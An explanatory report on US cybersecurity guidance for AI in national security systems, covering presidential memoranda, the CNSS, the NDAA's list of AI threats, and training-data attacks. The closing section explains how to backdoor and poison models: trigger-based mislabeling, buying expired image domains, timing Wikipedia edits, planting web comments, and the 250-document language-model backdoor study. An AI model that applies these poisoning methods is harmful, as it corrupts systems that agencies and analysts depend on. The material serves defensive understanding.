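# Cybersecurity guidance for AI in US national security systems: threats, minimum requirements and interoperability

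## National security systems and who sets their security rules

National security systems (NSS) are the US government computer systems that handle classified information or directly serve military and intelligence missions. They include intelligence databases, military command networks and the computers inside weapons, and they follow different security rules from other federal computers. Agencies have begun to build AI models into these systems. An attacker can make a model fail in ways that older software did not, by corrupting the data the model learns from or planting instructions in a document it will later read.

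In October 2024 President Biden told the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes US codes and intercepts foreign communications, to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems (NSS). His memorandum, NSM-25, said the guidance should counter malicious exploitation and let agencies share AI. President Trump replaced NSM-25 with a new memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, and on 12 June he signed NSPM-12, which reorganized the cybersecurity of NSS as a whole. Any rule about AI in these systems has to work through two older mechanisms, a statutory definition and a standard procedure that a system goes through before anyone may switch it on.

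### What counts as a national security system

Congress defined national security systems in 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(6). A system qualifies if it involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, or the command and control of military forces; if it is an integral part of a weapon; or if it is critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission. It also qualifies if its operators protect it at all times under the procedures for classified information. Systems that contractors run for an agency can also qualify.

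A classified intelligence database qualifies as an NSS on both grounds, while the Department of Agriculture's payroll system qualifies on neither. Congress excluded routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, but the exclusion applies only to systems that would otherwise qualify only because they are critical to a mission. A classified payroll file that listed undercover officers would still be an NSS.

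President Trump's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (NSPM-12, 2026) also slightly expanded the term NSS to include some further systems that Congress describes elsewhere in the U.S. Code. These are Pentagon and intelligence agency systems, classified or not, that process information whose theft, alteration or loss would have "a debilitating impact on the mission".

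A harder case is an intelligence analyst's search tool, itself an NSS, that sends questions to a commercial AI model running in a cloud accredited for classified work. The US military has reached deals with seven technology companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to a headline in SecurityWeek's *White House Issues Memo to Bolster NSS Cybersecurity*. In this case, the questions are classified and the cloud company runs the machines as an agency contractor, so the copy of the model that answers the questions falls inside the definition, as do the servers it runs on. But the developer trained the model earlier, on its own machines, for all its customers. NSS rules did not apply to that training because nobody was operating those machines on behalf of an agency.

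The case is less clear if the tool is unclassified, such as a planning program critical to a military mission, and calls a model that many agencies share. Congress defined an NSS by its function and contents but left open where one system ends and the next begins. Whether the model is part of the planning program or a separate service therefore depends largely on where officials draw the boundary when they approve the program. For cloud services, NSPM-12 gave the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that sets requirements for all NSS, 120 days to ask accredited providers for recommended secure configurations. Clouds that support compartmented intelligence missions are exempt, and the CIA and the committee must negotiate over the commercial cloud services that the CIA already provides to others. These provisions cover how agencies set up the cloud, not how the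 model inside it was trained.

### What there is to protect

An AI component is the part of a larger system made up of a model and the data, software and interfaces it needs. In the analyst's tool, for example, the model acquired its behavior from texts or images, called training data. Training produced the model weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. The weights are stored in an ordinary computer file, and anyone who copies it can run the model elsewhere. Other software loads the weights, feeds in the analyst's question and returns the answer, and much of that code typically comes from outside suppliers.

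Two more parts operate only when the tool is in use. Before the model answers, the tool may search a store of intelligence reports and place the relevant passages next to the question. These passages shape the answer even though they were not in the model's training data. The tool may also let the model call other programs to query a database, send a message or run code, which means a misled model can act on a bad answer as well as give one.

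Different people usually manage the parts of an AI system, which complicates security. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) distinguishes the model from the infrastructure it runs on, and recommends close attention to inheritance, where the model relies on protections the infrastructure already has. For example, encrypted disks and guarded server rooms protect the weights from theft, but they do nothing about bad training data. The people who build the model therefore need to know which protections they have inherited and which they still have to supply.

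Security staff sort possible harms into three categories, which Congress defined alongside the NSS. Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure. A model trained on classified reports breaches confidentiality if it repeats a passage to a user who lacks the clearance. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and includes authenticity. An attacker damages integrity by slipping mislabeled photographs into the training data so that the model mistakes missile launchers for trucks. Availability means timely and reliable access. It fails if an attacker floods the model with long requests and a warning center has to wait an hour for its answer, even if every answer is correct and no secret has leaked.

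According to the Department of Defense guide, confidentiality and integrity are often the main concerns for AI, and availability becomes more important where forces depend on timely information. Established practice is probably least suited to protecting integrity. Administrators normally detect tampering by checking whether a file has changed since its maker released it. A model corrupted during training will pass this check because its file has not changed since release.

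### The risk management process

Agencies use a procedure called the Risk Management Framework to decide how much protection a system needs and whether it is safe enough to run. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce, publishes the framework. It consists of a preparation stage followed by six steps.

The first step is to categorize the system. Its owner lists the kinds of information the system will handle and rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The analyst's tool might rate high for confidentiality and integrity and moderate for availability. The Pentagon's guide urges AI teams to do this as early as possible and to include the data scientists, because a rating made without knowledge of the training data can easily be wrong.

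Next, the owner selects controls, which are specific technical or procedural safeguards, such as a limit on who may open an account or a rule about what the system must log. NIST Special Publication 800-53 catalogs hundreds of controls for all kinds of federal systems. CNSS Instruction 1253 explains how to choose among them for an NSS. Staff use the system's ratings to look up its baseline, the set of controls that every system with those ratings must start from. The instruction keeps the three ratings separate, so a system that holds highly sensitive information but can tolerate delays does not also need the strictest availability controls. Since October 2023, the Pentagon has applied Revision 5 of the instruction to all its systems, including those that are not NSS.

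Owners may then tailor the baseline by adding, removing or adjusting controls. The Department of Defense does not allow them to use tailoring to skip steps or accept unmanageable risks. It requires them to record each departure from the baseline in the system's security plan and track any remaining risk until it is closed.

The system's owner implements the controls, and assessors check that they are in place and working. A senior official called the authorizing official reads the results, weighs the remaining risk against the mission, and decides whether to accept it. If the official accepts the risk, the system receives an authorization to operate. Two officials can decide differently on similar evidence because the decision is a personal judgment by the person accountable for the risk. Monitoring then continues for as long as the system runs.

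AI makes that last step harder. Teams may retrain or replace a model, or change its data, while the system is in use, so the system in operation comes to differ from the one the assessors examined. Its outputs can also become more sensitive than its inputs, for instance when a model combines scattered unclassified facts into information that should be classified. The Pentagon's guide recommends that owners review the outputs at least at every re-authorization and consider whether the system now belongs in a different category.

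In September 2025 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, announced an apparent replacement for these arrangements. The Department of War (2025) called the Risk Management Framework "previous", criticized its static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments, and introduced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct with five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring and live dashboards track a system once it goes into service, which is attractive for models that change in use.

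The construct may change less than its announcement suggests. Its first three phases correspond roughly to the old steps from categorization to assessment. Authorization has no phase of its own, but it remains among the construct's ten principles, which aim for "constant" authorization maintained through monitoring. Reciprocity, one agency's acceptance of another's assessment, is also among them. The announcement did not mention or withdraw Special Publication 800-53 or Instruction 1253. *Understanding the DoD’s New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (Price, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argued that NIST's original guidance for the framework already contained the key to making the construct work. The construct belongs to one department, and the State Department and the CIA do not take their procedures from it.

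NSPM-12 is stronger evidence of continuity. It came nine months later and made NIST's standards the minimum for every NSS unless the CNSS decides otherwise. So the Pentagon has changed the timing and the labels, and perhaps the culture, but the catalog of controls and the need for an official's approval remain. The baselines could still change, because NSPM-12 gave the CNSS 90 days to review all its policies, directives and instructions, including Instruction 1253, and another 90 to rescind or harmonize them. If the committee uses the full 180 days, that work ends on 9 December 2026.

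### Who decides

Under section 3557 of the U.S. Code, the head of an agency that runs an NSS is responsible for ensuring that it is protected in proportion to the possible harm and for following the standards for NSS "as directed by the President". Because the President directs these standards, many of the rules come from presidential memoranda, which a later president can revoke.

NSPM-12 cancelled two earlier presidential directives, National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8. The first, from July 1990, had governed NSS for almost 36 years. The second followed from a 2021 order in which President Biden set new protections for civilian networks but exempted NSS until a separate memorandum could cover them. That memorandum, issued in January 2022, required NSS to have at least the same network protections as civilian systems, according to the White House's *President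 Biden Signs National Security Memorandum* (2022). President Trump kept that principle in NSPM-12, which requires NSS to match or exceed the rules for other federal systems.

The memorandum also re-established the CNSS with a new structure, ten days after the White House (2026) had given the existing committee 30 days, from 2 June, to prioritize the cyber defense of NSS. The committee has four members, each of whom acts through a subordinate. The Secretary of War acts through his department's chief information officer, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, acts through the chief information officer for those agencies. The Director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, acts through the Federal Chief Information Officer, and the Director of the NSA acts through a deputy. A member of the National Security Council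 staff chairs the committee. The CIA, the Department of Commerce and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, are among those that may recommend advisers, but they have no seat.

The committee's main task is to set baseline requirements for all NSS, and agencies must comply with its directives. It must also run an online library of those requirements, in machine-readable form, on unclassified, secret and top secret networks. Agencies should eventually be able to find the rules for their AI in one place.

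The NSA Director is also the National Manager, the technical authority for the security of NSS. NSPM-12 makes the National Manager responsible for cryptography, for a center that evaluates and certifies the security of NSS, and for testing cross-domain solutions, the approved devices that move information between networks of different classification. The National Manager also measures how well agencies defend their systems and can issue emergency directives. The NSA formally has one voice among four, but it probably has more influence than that suggests, because it supplies the committee's permanent staff, its technical advice and much of its information about threats. The Pentagon's chief information officer, however, supervises the staff.

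A 2022 law, amended in 2023, refers to minimum requirements that the National Manager, rather than the committee, establishes for the intelligence agencies' NSS. The National Manager must update them at least every two years. The head of an intelligence agency may exempt a system under procedures that the National Manager writes, and Congress receives an annual report on the exemptions. NSPM-12 leaves existing law in force, so intelligence agencies have two sources of minimum requirements, which may differ.

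Civilian agencies have had nearly the opposite problem. The Departments of State, Energy and Commerce all handle classified information, and so all run NSS. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue binding cybersecurity orders for ordinary civilian systems but not for NSS, and the U.S. Code leaves OMB only the oversight of compliance and the duty to report to Congress. Congress had OMB's fuller powers delegated to the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, but only for their own systems. Under these provisions, a classified network at a civilian agency had a responsible agency head and rules to follow, but no obvious supervisor with the staff to check compliance.

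Attackers have no reason to treat civilian NSS differently from military ones, since civilian NSS support military and intelligence missions and a leak does the same damage whichever department's network it comes from. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) promised civilian agencies' NSS a defense commensurate with that of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, without "gaps or weak links". NSPM-12 accordingly put the Federal Chief Information Officer in charge of checking compliance at civilian agencies, except in the parts that belong to the intelligence community, and allowed the NSA to lend personnel for the job. It also ordered every agency to keep an inventory of its NSS and set up a working group to determine which civilian systems are NSS. The working group's task implies that agencies still did not agree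 on what the definition of NSS covered, 12 years after Congress enacted its current text.

### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policies. The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. "Super Intelligence" therefore covers simple image classifiers as well as the most capable language models, whether or not they outperform people.

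*What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order, number 14434, does not alter any statute. Agencies also need not rewrite older documents. But the order did start a 60-day process to draft a new definition for Congress to consider, and a broader or narrower definition could change what existing AI laws cover. The NSA's AI Security Center has already changed its name to the Super Intelligence Security Center, according to an NSA press release (2026). Anyone looking for the government's rules on the subject now has to search under both names.

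## The orders to write minimum AI security guidance

President Biden's order to the NSA consists of two sentences in subsection 4.2(e)(ii)(J) of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. He told "covered agencies" to implement any cybersecurity guidance or direction on AI that the National Manager issued, and gave the National Manager 150 days to issue minimum guidance or direction for AI used as a component of NSS. The two sentences are no longer binding, but the orders that replaced them resolve only some of the ambiguities in the original wording.

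### What the clause required

President Biden defined covered agencies as every agency in the intelligence community, plus any other federal agency when it uses AI as a component of an NSS. He excluded the Executive Office of the President. The Department of Agriculture would not have been a covered agency if it only used a chatbot to answer farmers' questions, but it would have been if it added an AI model to a classified network.

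The National Manager could issue "guidance and/or direction". Guidance is normally advisory and direction mandatory, but here covered agencies had to implement either. The choice could still have mattered, because agencies can satisfy a list of good practices in many ways, while a binding operational directive, which the National Manager could also issue at the time, gives them less choice in how to comply.

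A recent audit suggests that officials notice the difference between a memo and a department instruction. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects that were supposed to follow a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the memo's principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, "so it's not a department instruction." The sample covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the memo's weak status may not be the main reason for the misalignment.

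"Minimum" presumably meant that agencies could do more than the guidance required but not less. President Biden did not specify what it should contain. The same list required minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI, such as checks on data quality and continuing human oversight, but only for uses that could create serious risks to national security, safety or people's rights. The cybersecurity minimum was for every AI component of an NSS, including one that only sorted maintenance reports. Agencies could also set up a process to waive the high-impact practices, but the cybersecurity clause had no waiver provision.

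The minimum guidance applied only to AI "used as a component of NSS" (national security systems), so it did not cover AI on ordinary office networks. President Biden did not explain when a separate service becomes a component, so it was unclear whether a shared model counts as one when a planning program calls it.

The 150 days ended on 23 March 2025, after which the National Manager was to issue further guidance "periodically". Seven departments and the Director of National Intelligence, who acted for all 18 intelligence organizations, had until 22 April to add the minimum requirements to their own guidance on governing AI in NSS. Other covered agencies with AI in their NSS had the same duty. Staff would have found the security rules alongside the rules on who could approve AI and for what purpose. But at least eight bodies would each have adapted the same minimum requirements, and their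 versions could easily have diverged. President Biden seems to have expected this, since he ordered an annual meeting to harmonize the departments' guidance, including on security and accreditation.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The stated aims of the National Manager's guidance were interoperability and reducing the risks from "malicious actors exploiting new technologies". That phrase could mean attackers who exploit an agency's AI, for example by planting instructions in a report that an analyst's model will read. It could also mean attackers who use AI themselves, for example to search an agency's network for unpatched machines.

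To protect a model from planted instructions, its developers have to control what it reads and restrict which programs it can call. Network administrators have a different task, keeping out intruders who use AI, and that mostly requires doing familiar things faster and more thoroughly. The NSA's 2026 advice on such intruders recommended network inventories, multi-factor authentication and prompt patching, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). These measures are just as useful to an agency that has no AI, and none of them would stop a model from obeying a planted instruction.

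For that reason, President Biden probably meant attacks on agencies' AI. Outside the intelligence community, the clause covered an agency only if it used AI in an NSS. Leaving out agencies without their own AI would have made little sense if he had wanted to protect networks from attackers' AI. Elsewhere in NSM-25, he warned that malicious actors might undermine the accuracy of agencies' AI systems or extract sensitive information from them.

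He dealt with adversaries' use of AI separately, in a classified annex and in an order telling the NSA to test how far models could speed up cyberattacks. The National Manager would therefore probably have satisfied the clause by writing only about protecting AI components, but would not have satisfied it by writing only about AI-assisted intruders.

### Whether the NSA issued the guidance

The National Manager does not appear to have published any guidance under the clause. The deadline fell two months after President Trump took office, and he rescinded NSM-25 just over 14 months later.

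The NSA published documents on AI security during that time. The one most easily mistaken for the minimum guidance is about securing the data used to train and operate AI. It is listed under 22 May 2025 in the NSA's *Press Releases & Statements*, two months after the deadline. The NSA wrote it with international partners as a set of best practices, and did not present it as the National Manager's direction to agencies.

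President Biden had ordered that kind of publication in a different part of NSM-25. In subsection 3.3(h)(ii), he told the NSA's AI Security Center and several other bodies to publish unclassified guidance, where appropriate, on AI vulnerabilities and how to avoid them. The NSA's public information sheets fit that order much better. An agency that followed all of them would have improved its security but could not have concluded that it met the National Manager's minimum.

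The minimum guidance may exist without being public. The NSA restricts some of its guidance to people with a Defense Department access card, and guidance for classified systems might itself be classified. President Biden did not require the National Manager to publish anything under the clause, but he wanted the departments' own guidance to be public where feasible. The public would therefore have been most likely to see the minimum as restated in the departments' guidance.

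### What replaced the clause

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He did not define associated guidance, but a minimum written under NSM-25's clause would be an obvious example. The ordinary security baselines for NSS did not depend on NSM-25 and stayed in force, as did the minimum requirements that the National Manager sets for intelligence agencies by law. In place of the clause, the President ordered a new policy on governing AI in NSS and a new strategy that sets baseline AI security practices.

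| | NSM-25 clause | NSPM-11, section 3(c) | NSPM-11, section 5(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Document** | Minimum cybersecurity guidance or direction | Policy on governing AI use in NSS | Joint strategy and guidance with baseline AI security practices |
| **Purpose** | Counter malicious actors and make AI interoperable | Govern AI use, consistently with the rules for other federal systems where appropriate | Protect the country's most critical AI systems |
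| **Author** | National Manager | CNSS and the OMB Director | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and National Manager |
| **Deadline** | 23 March 2025 | 3 September 2026 | 3 October 2026 |
| **Review** | New guidance "periodically" | Agencies review their own related guidance every year | Four senior officials review it before publication; no date for later updates |
| **Publicity** | No rule, but departments' guidance public where feasible | No rule | Publication expected after review |

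Section 5(e) makes clear that the strategy is about protecting AI, not about attackers who use it, which the phrase "malicious exploitation" had left unclear. The strategy is to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. NSPM-11 also defines AI security more broadly than President Biden did. His definition concerned attacks, theft and damage, while President Trump's covers every layer of the technology, from chips and data pipelines to finished applications, and is not limited to hostile acts. A faulty update that shut down a warning center's model could therefore count as a security failure even if no enemy was involved.

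Interoperability does not appear in either order. President Trump made it part of his general policy on AI and ordered agencies to set up joint exchanges for data and models, but the officials writing the baseline do not have to take sharing into account. They may well do so anyway, since three of them must also set up the exchanges.

The biggest change has been in who writes the guidance. President Biden gave the job to the National Manager alone, although he also expected agencies to follow any direction on AI security from the CNSS. Under President Trump, the National Manager is one of three authors of the security strategy and has one seat on the committee that writes the governance policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) moved authority further toward the committee. It gave the CNSS until 10 September 2026 to decide which of the National Manager's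 binding operational directives to keep and reissue as its own. The National Manager was then to rescind the originals as appropriate.

A committee is likely to take longer to decide than one official, but its members also oversee the agencies that will have to comply. The OMB Director's role should help most at civilian agencies, where supervision of NSS has been weakest.

The sequence in NSPM-11 is harder to defend than the one in NSM-25, under which the security minimum came first and departments then built it into their governance rules. NSPM-11 made the governance policy due a month before the baseline security practices, and nobody has orders to combine them. President Trump also omitted the sentence that required agencies to implement the minimum. The CNSS could create that obligation by adopting the practices in a directive, but until it does, agencies could reasonably disagree about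 whether the baseline binds them.

### Congress's order to the Pentagon

Congress has given the Pentagon a separate order, which a president cannot rescind by memorandum. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security and governance. The policy must cover all the Pentagon's AI, whether or not it is in a national security system, but it does not apply to the State Department or the CIA.

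Congress named seven threats that the policy must address:

- **Model serialization attacks**, which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model, so that the code runs when someone loads it.
- **Model tampering**, or unauthorized changes to the model itself.
- **Data leakage**, in which a system reveals information it should keep secret.
- **Prompt injection**, in which an attacker places instructions in material the AI reads.
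- **Model extraction**, in which an attacker asks a model so many questions that the answers are enough to build a copy.
- **Jailbreaks**, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions.
- **Supply chain attacks**, which reach a system through a company that provides part of it.

All seven items on the list concern the security of the Pentagon's own AI, and none covers an intruder's use of AI. The text also omits data poisoning, the corruption of training data, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists it. The omission probably matters little. Congress introduced the list with "including", so the Pentagon can add to it, and the policy must in any case set standards for protecting AI systems from corruption. The next section of the act, on security requirements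 for AI contractors, covers data poisoning.

The policy must also provide for workforce training and for security measures throughout a system's life, draw on industry-recognized frameworks, and set standards for testing and monitoring. These requirements are more specific than anything in the two presidential memoranda, but the Secretary of Defense can still decide how strict each measure should be.

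Congress also required a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on how well existing measures worked. The report had to identify gaps, assess the risks from AI software used with or without authorization, and consider whether commercial security products could help. The policy was due 11 weeks earlier, so the Pentagon had to write its new rules before it had to report the gaps in existing measures, although it could have done the underlying review sooner.

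In section 6601 of the same act, Congress told the Director of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. This is the closest thing in law to the order in NSM-25. But the Congressional Research Service describes the guidance as covering weaknesses in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain, and does not mention minimum requirements for NSS or a duty on agencies to follow the guidance.

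### What has become public

By early December 2026, the deadlines for the governance policy, the joint security strategy, the Pentagon's AI security policy and its report to Congress had all passed. None of these documents appears to be public, but readers can mistake several similar public documents for them.

On 16 October 2026, 13 days after the joint strategy was due, the NSA and two civilian agencies, NIST and CISA, released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It contains ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organizations that train or evaluate the most capable agents. Their definition of an incident excludes actions that an adversary directed, which are the main concern of anyone defending an NSS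 from attack.

The AI tailoring guide that the Department of Defense issued in July 2025 is a possible candidate for the Pentagon's policy. It appeared five months before Congress passed section 1512, so the department cannot have written it in response, but could use it as a foundation.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, is a stronger candidate because it is recent, public and binding. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers must treat code written by AI as unverified, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. For proprietary software, they may use only AI tools that meet the requirements in the tailoring guide and have formal cybersecurity approval, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets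 Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This makes part of the guide compulsory for these developers. But the instruction covers how the department writes and reuses software. AI systems that identify targets or summarize intelligence also need protection after development, which is the larger subject of section 1512.

Officials may have met their deadlines despite the lack of public copies. Congress required the Pentagon to send its report to two committees but did not require it to publish the report or the policy. The CNSS's online library is for the owners and operators of NSS, not the public. The four officials who must review the joint strategy before publication may have received it on time. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a similar silence about another deadline in the defense act. By the end of June, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had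 set up a required committee on advanced AI, but the paper says this is not necessarily a cause for concern because the law did not oblige the department to announce it.

There are also reasons to suspect delay. President Trump assigned the CNSS the governance policy a week before he re-established the committee with a new structure. He then told it to revise its operating procedures and issue a roadmap, as well as review all its policies, a task due a week after the governance policy. At the Pentagon, Secretary Pete Hegseth had already set a different priority in a January memo on AI strategy. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that "speed wins" and its warning that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Some of the documents are probably late, but an outsider cannot tell which. Companies that want to supply AI for NSS may therefore have to design products without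 knowing the minimum that agencies will apply.

### The dispute over NSPM-11

The White House presented NSPM-11 as a correction to NSM-25. Its *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and a dangerous dependence on single vendors. It also argued that military and intelligence staff needed faster access to the best AI.

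These criticisms hardly apply to the cybersecurity clause, which had no ideological content. The complaint about vendors also fits the text of NSM-25 poorly, because President Biden had asked procurement officials to make it easier for inexperienced companies to compete, though agencies may have become dependent on single suppliers anyway. The argument about speed is more persuasive. Biden ordered agencies to approve AI faster, but he also required governance boards, annual inventories and several layers of guidance, all of which take staff time.

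The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) to the removal of limits in the framework published with NSM-25, which had banned some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for others. NSPM-11 promises to respect civil liberties but gives agencies no comparable instructions on how to do so. EPIC also objected to wording about the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States.

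EPIC's description of the memorandum is accurate, and the loss of safeguards could affect security as well as rights. The testing and continuous monitoring that NSM-25 required for high-impact AI can also reveal tampering with a model. But EPIC wrote four days after President Trump signed NSPM-11. The governance policy he ordered in section 3(c) could restore some of these safeguards, though nobody outside government can check whether it does while it remains unpublished.

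Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, were more favorable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, rejected the idea that NSPM-11 was simply deregulation. He argued that because the government depends on models it did not build, it needs its own means of testing them and contracts that stop suppliers from disabling them. He saw a contrast with the Biden administration, which had routed tests of advanced models through NIST. That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because President Biden gave NIST the voluntary testing of models for public safety but left agencies to evaluate any AI they wanted for national security work.

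Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change between the two memoranda. The cybersecurity provisions largely support this view. Both presidents wanted common minimum requirements for AI security, gave the National Manager a part in writing them, and wanted the rules for AI in NSS to resemble those for other federal systems. Horowitz's main worry was whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out its promises of accountability. That worry is harder to dismiss because the documents that would put those promises into practice are not public.

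Both experts looked to Congress. Nguyen wanted it to write the main elements of NSPM-11 into law to make them a lasting commitment. Because Section 1512 is law, the Pentagon's duty to write an AI security policy survived the replacement of NSM-25 and would survive the replacement of NSPM-11. But Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish the policy, so only members of Congress and the officials they question can find out whether the Pentagon has complied.

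## Attacks on training data, model files and software suppliers

Congress's list of threats for the Pentagon includes three that can begin before an agency switches a system on: model serialization attacks, model tampering and supply chain attacks. Data poisoning, the corruption of training data, can also begin that early. The attacker may not need to break into a classified network, because the agency itself installs the corrupted component.

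### What poisoned data does to a model

Training software adjusts a model's weights so that the model's outputs better fit a large set of examples. The software does not distinguish legitimate examples from planted ones, so anyone who can add or alter enough of them can change what the model learns.

An attacker can poison a set of satellite photographs by scattering wrong labels through it, which makes a classifier trained on it less accurate across all categories. Poisoning can also damage a single category, so that the model mistakes missile launchers for trucks but recognizes everything else. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably reveal either problem, as long as the test images included enough launchers.

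A backdoor is much harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Suppose the attacker adds photographs to the training data of launchers with a yellow square on the roof, all labeled as trucks. The model learns to identify launchers correctly except when they have the yellow square, so testers who don't know about the square will see normal results.

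IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, announced the TrojAI program on this problem in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) confirms that backdoors stay dormant during normal testing. The program also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An agency that discovers a trigger therefore cannot be sure that anyone planted it.

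### How poisoned data gets in

Developers train large models on text and images from websites they do not control. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet written partly for owners of NSS, describes two cheap ways to exploit this.

Some image collections are lists of web addresses, from which each developer later downloads the pictures. If the owner of a website lets its registration lapse, an attacker can buy the domain name and replace the pictures, so that developers download different images from those the list's compilers saw. The NSA estimates that controlling enough of a collection for such an attack typically costs roughly $1,000, but as little as $60 in some cases.

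Attackers can also poison training data taken from Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. Even if volunteers correct the page soon afterwards, the false version stays in the copy that developers download. According to the NSA, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way.

These figures come from 2023 research into what attackers could do. A later sheet, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, states that adversaries are already poisoning training data. Its main support for the claim that this is already happening is the earlier guidance on data security, whose evidence on web poisoning is largely about feasibility. The sheet does not identify a real attack, though some may well have happened. It began as an Australian publication,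 which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) expanded with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA and NCSC-NZ. The NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists it under 13 March 2026.

Attackers can also plant text in training data by posting comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comment sections on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove junk and foreign-language pages. Multiplying the three figures suggests that about 0.13% of web pages could carry a planted comment into a training set.

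At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Targeting only pages with comment sections would reduce that to about 6,300, if every site accepted the comment. Automated posting could reach either number. However, Graf and colleagues tested only one publicly available set of filters, and the leading AI companies may use stricter ones.

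Purchased data carries the same risk, because the vendor may have gathered it from the same websites, or an intruder may have altered the vendor's copy before delivery. People who label data can corrupt it even more directly. For example, a dishonest contractor can label photographs that contain yellow squares as trucks. To notice, the buyer would have to recheck the labels, repeating the work it hired the contractor to do.

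Agencies may then fine-tune a purchased model by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. To poison these examples, an attacker usually needs access to the people or systems that prepare them. That is harder than posting a comment online, but the attacker can choose examples close to the model's eventual work, and there may be little later training to weaken their effect.

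The NSA sheet also covers problems that arise without an attacker. Duplicate examples, unrepresentative samples and missing descriptions of the data can all make a model less reliable. Data drift can too, when the inputs start to differ from the training data, for instance because a supplier switches from miles to kilometers. The NSA suggests that gradual changes in performance are more likely to be drift, while sudden ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb could help with a model that keeps learning in service, but it would miss a backdoor, which doesn't change performance until its trigger appears.

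### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more to an attack's success than their share of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because developers train them on more data.

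In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. The largest were trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, more than 20 times the standard amount for the smallest. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set.

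The researchers chose a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They tested the backdoor by measuring how much more unpredictable the model's writing became when they added the trigger to a prompt. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeable nonsense. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

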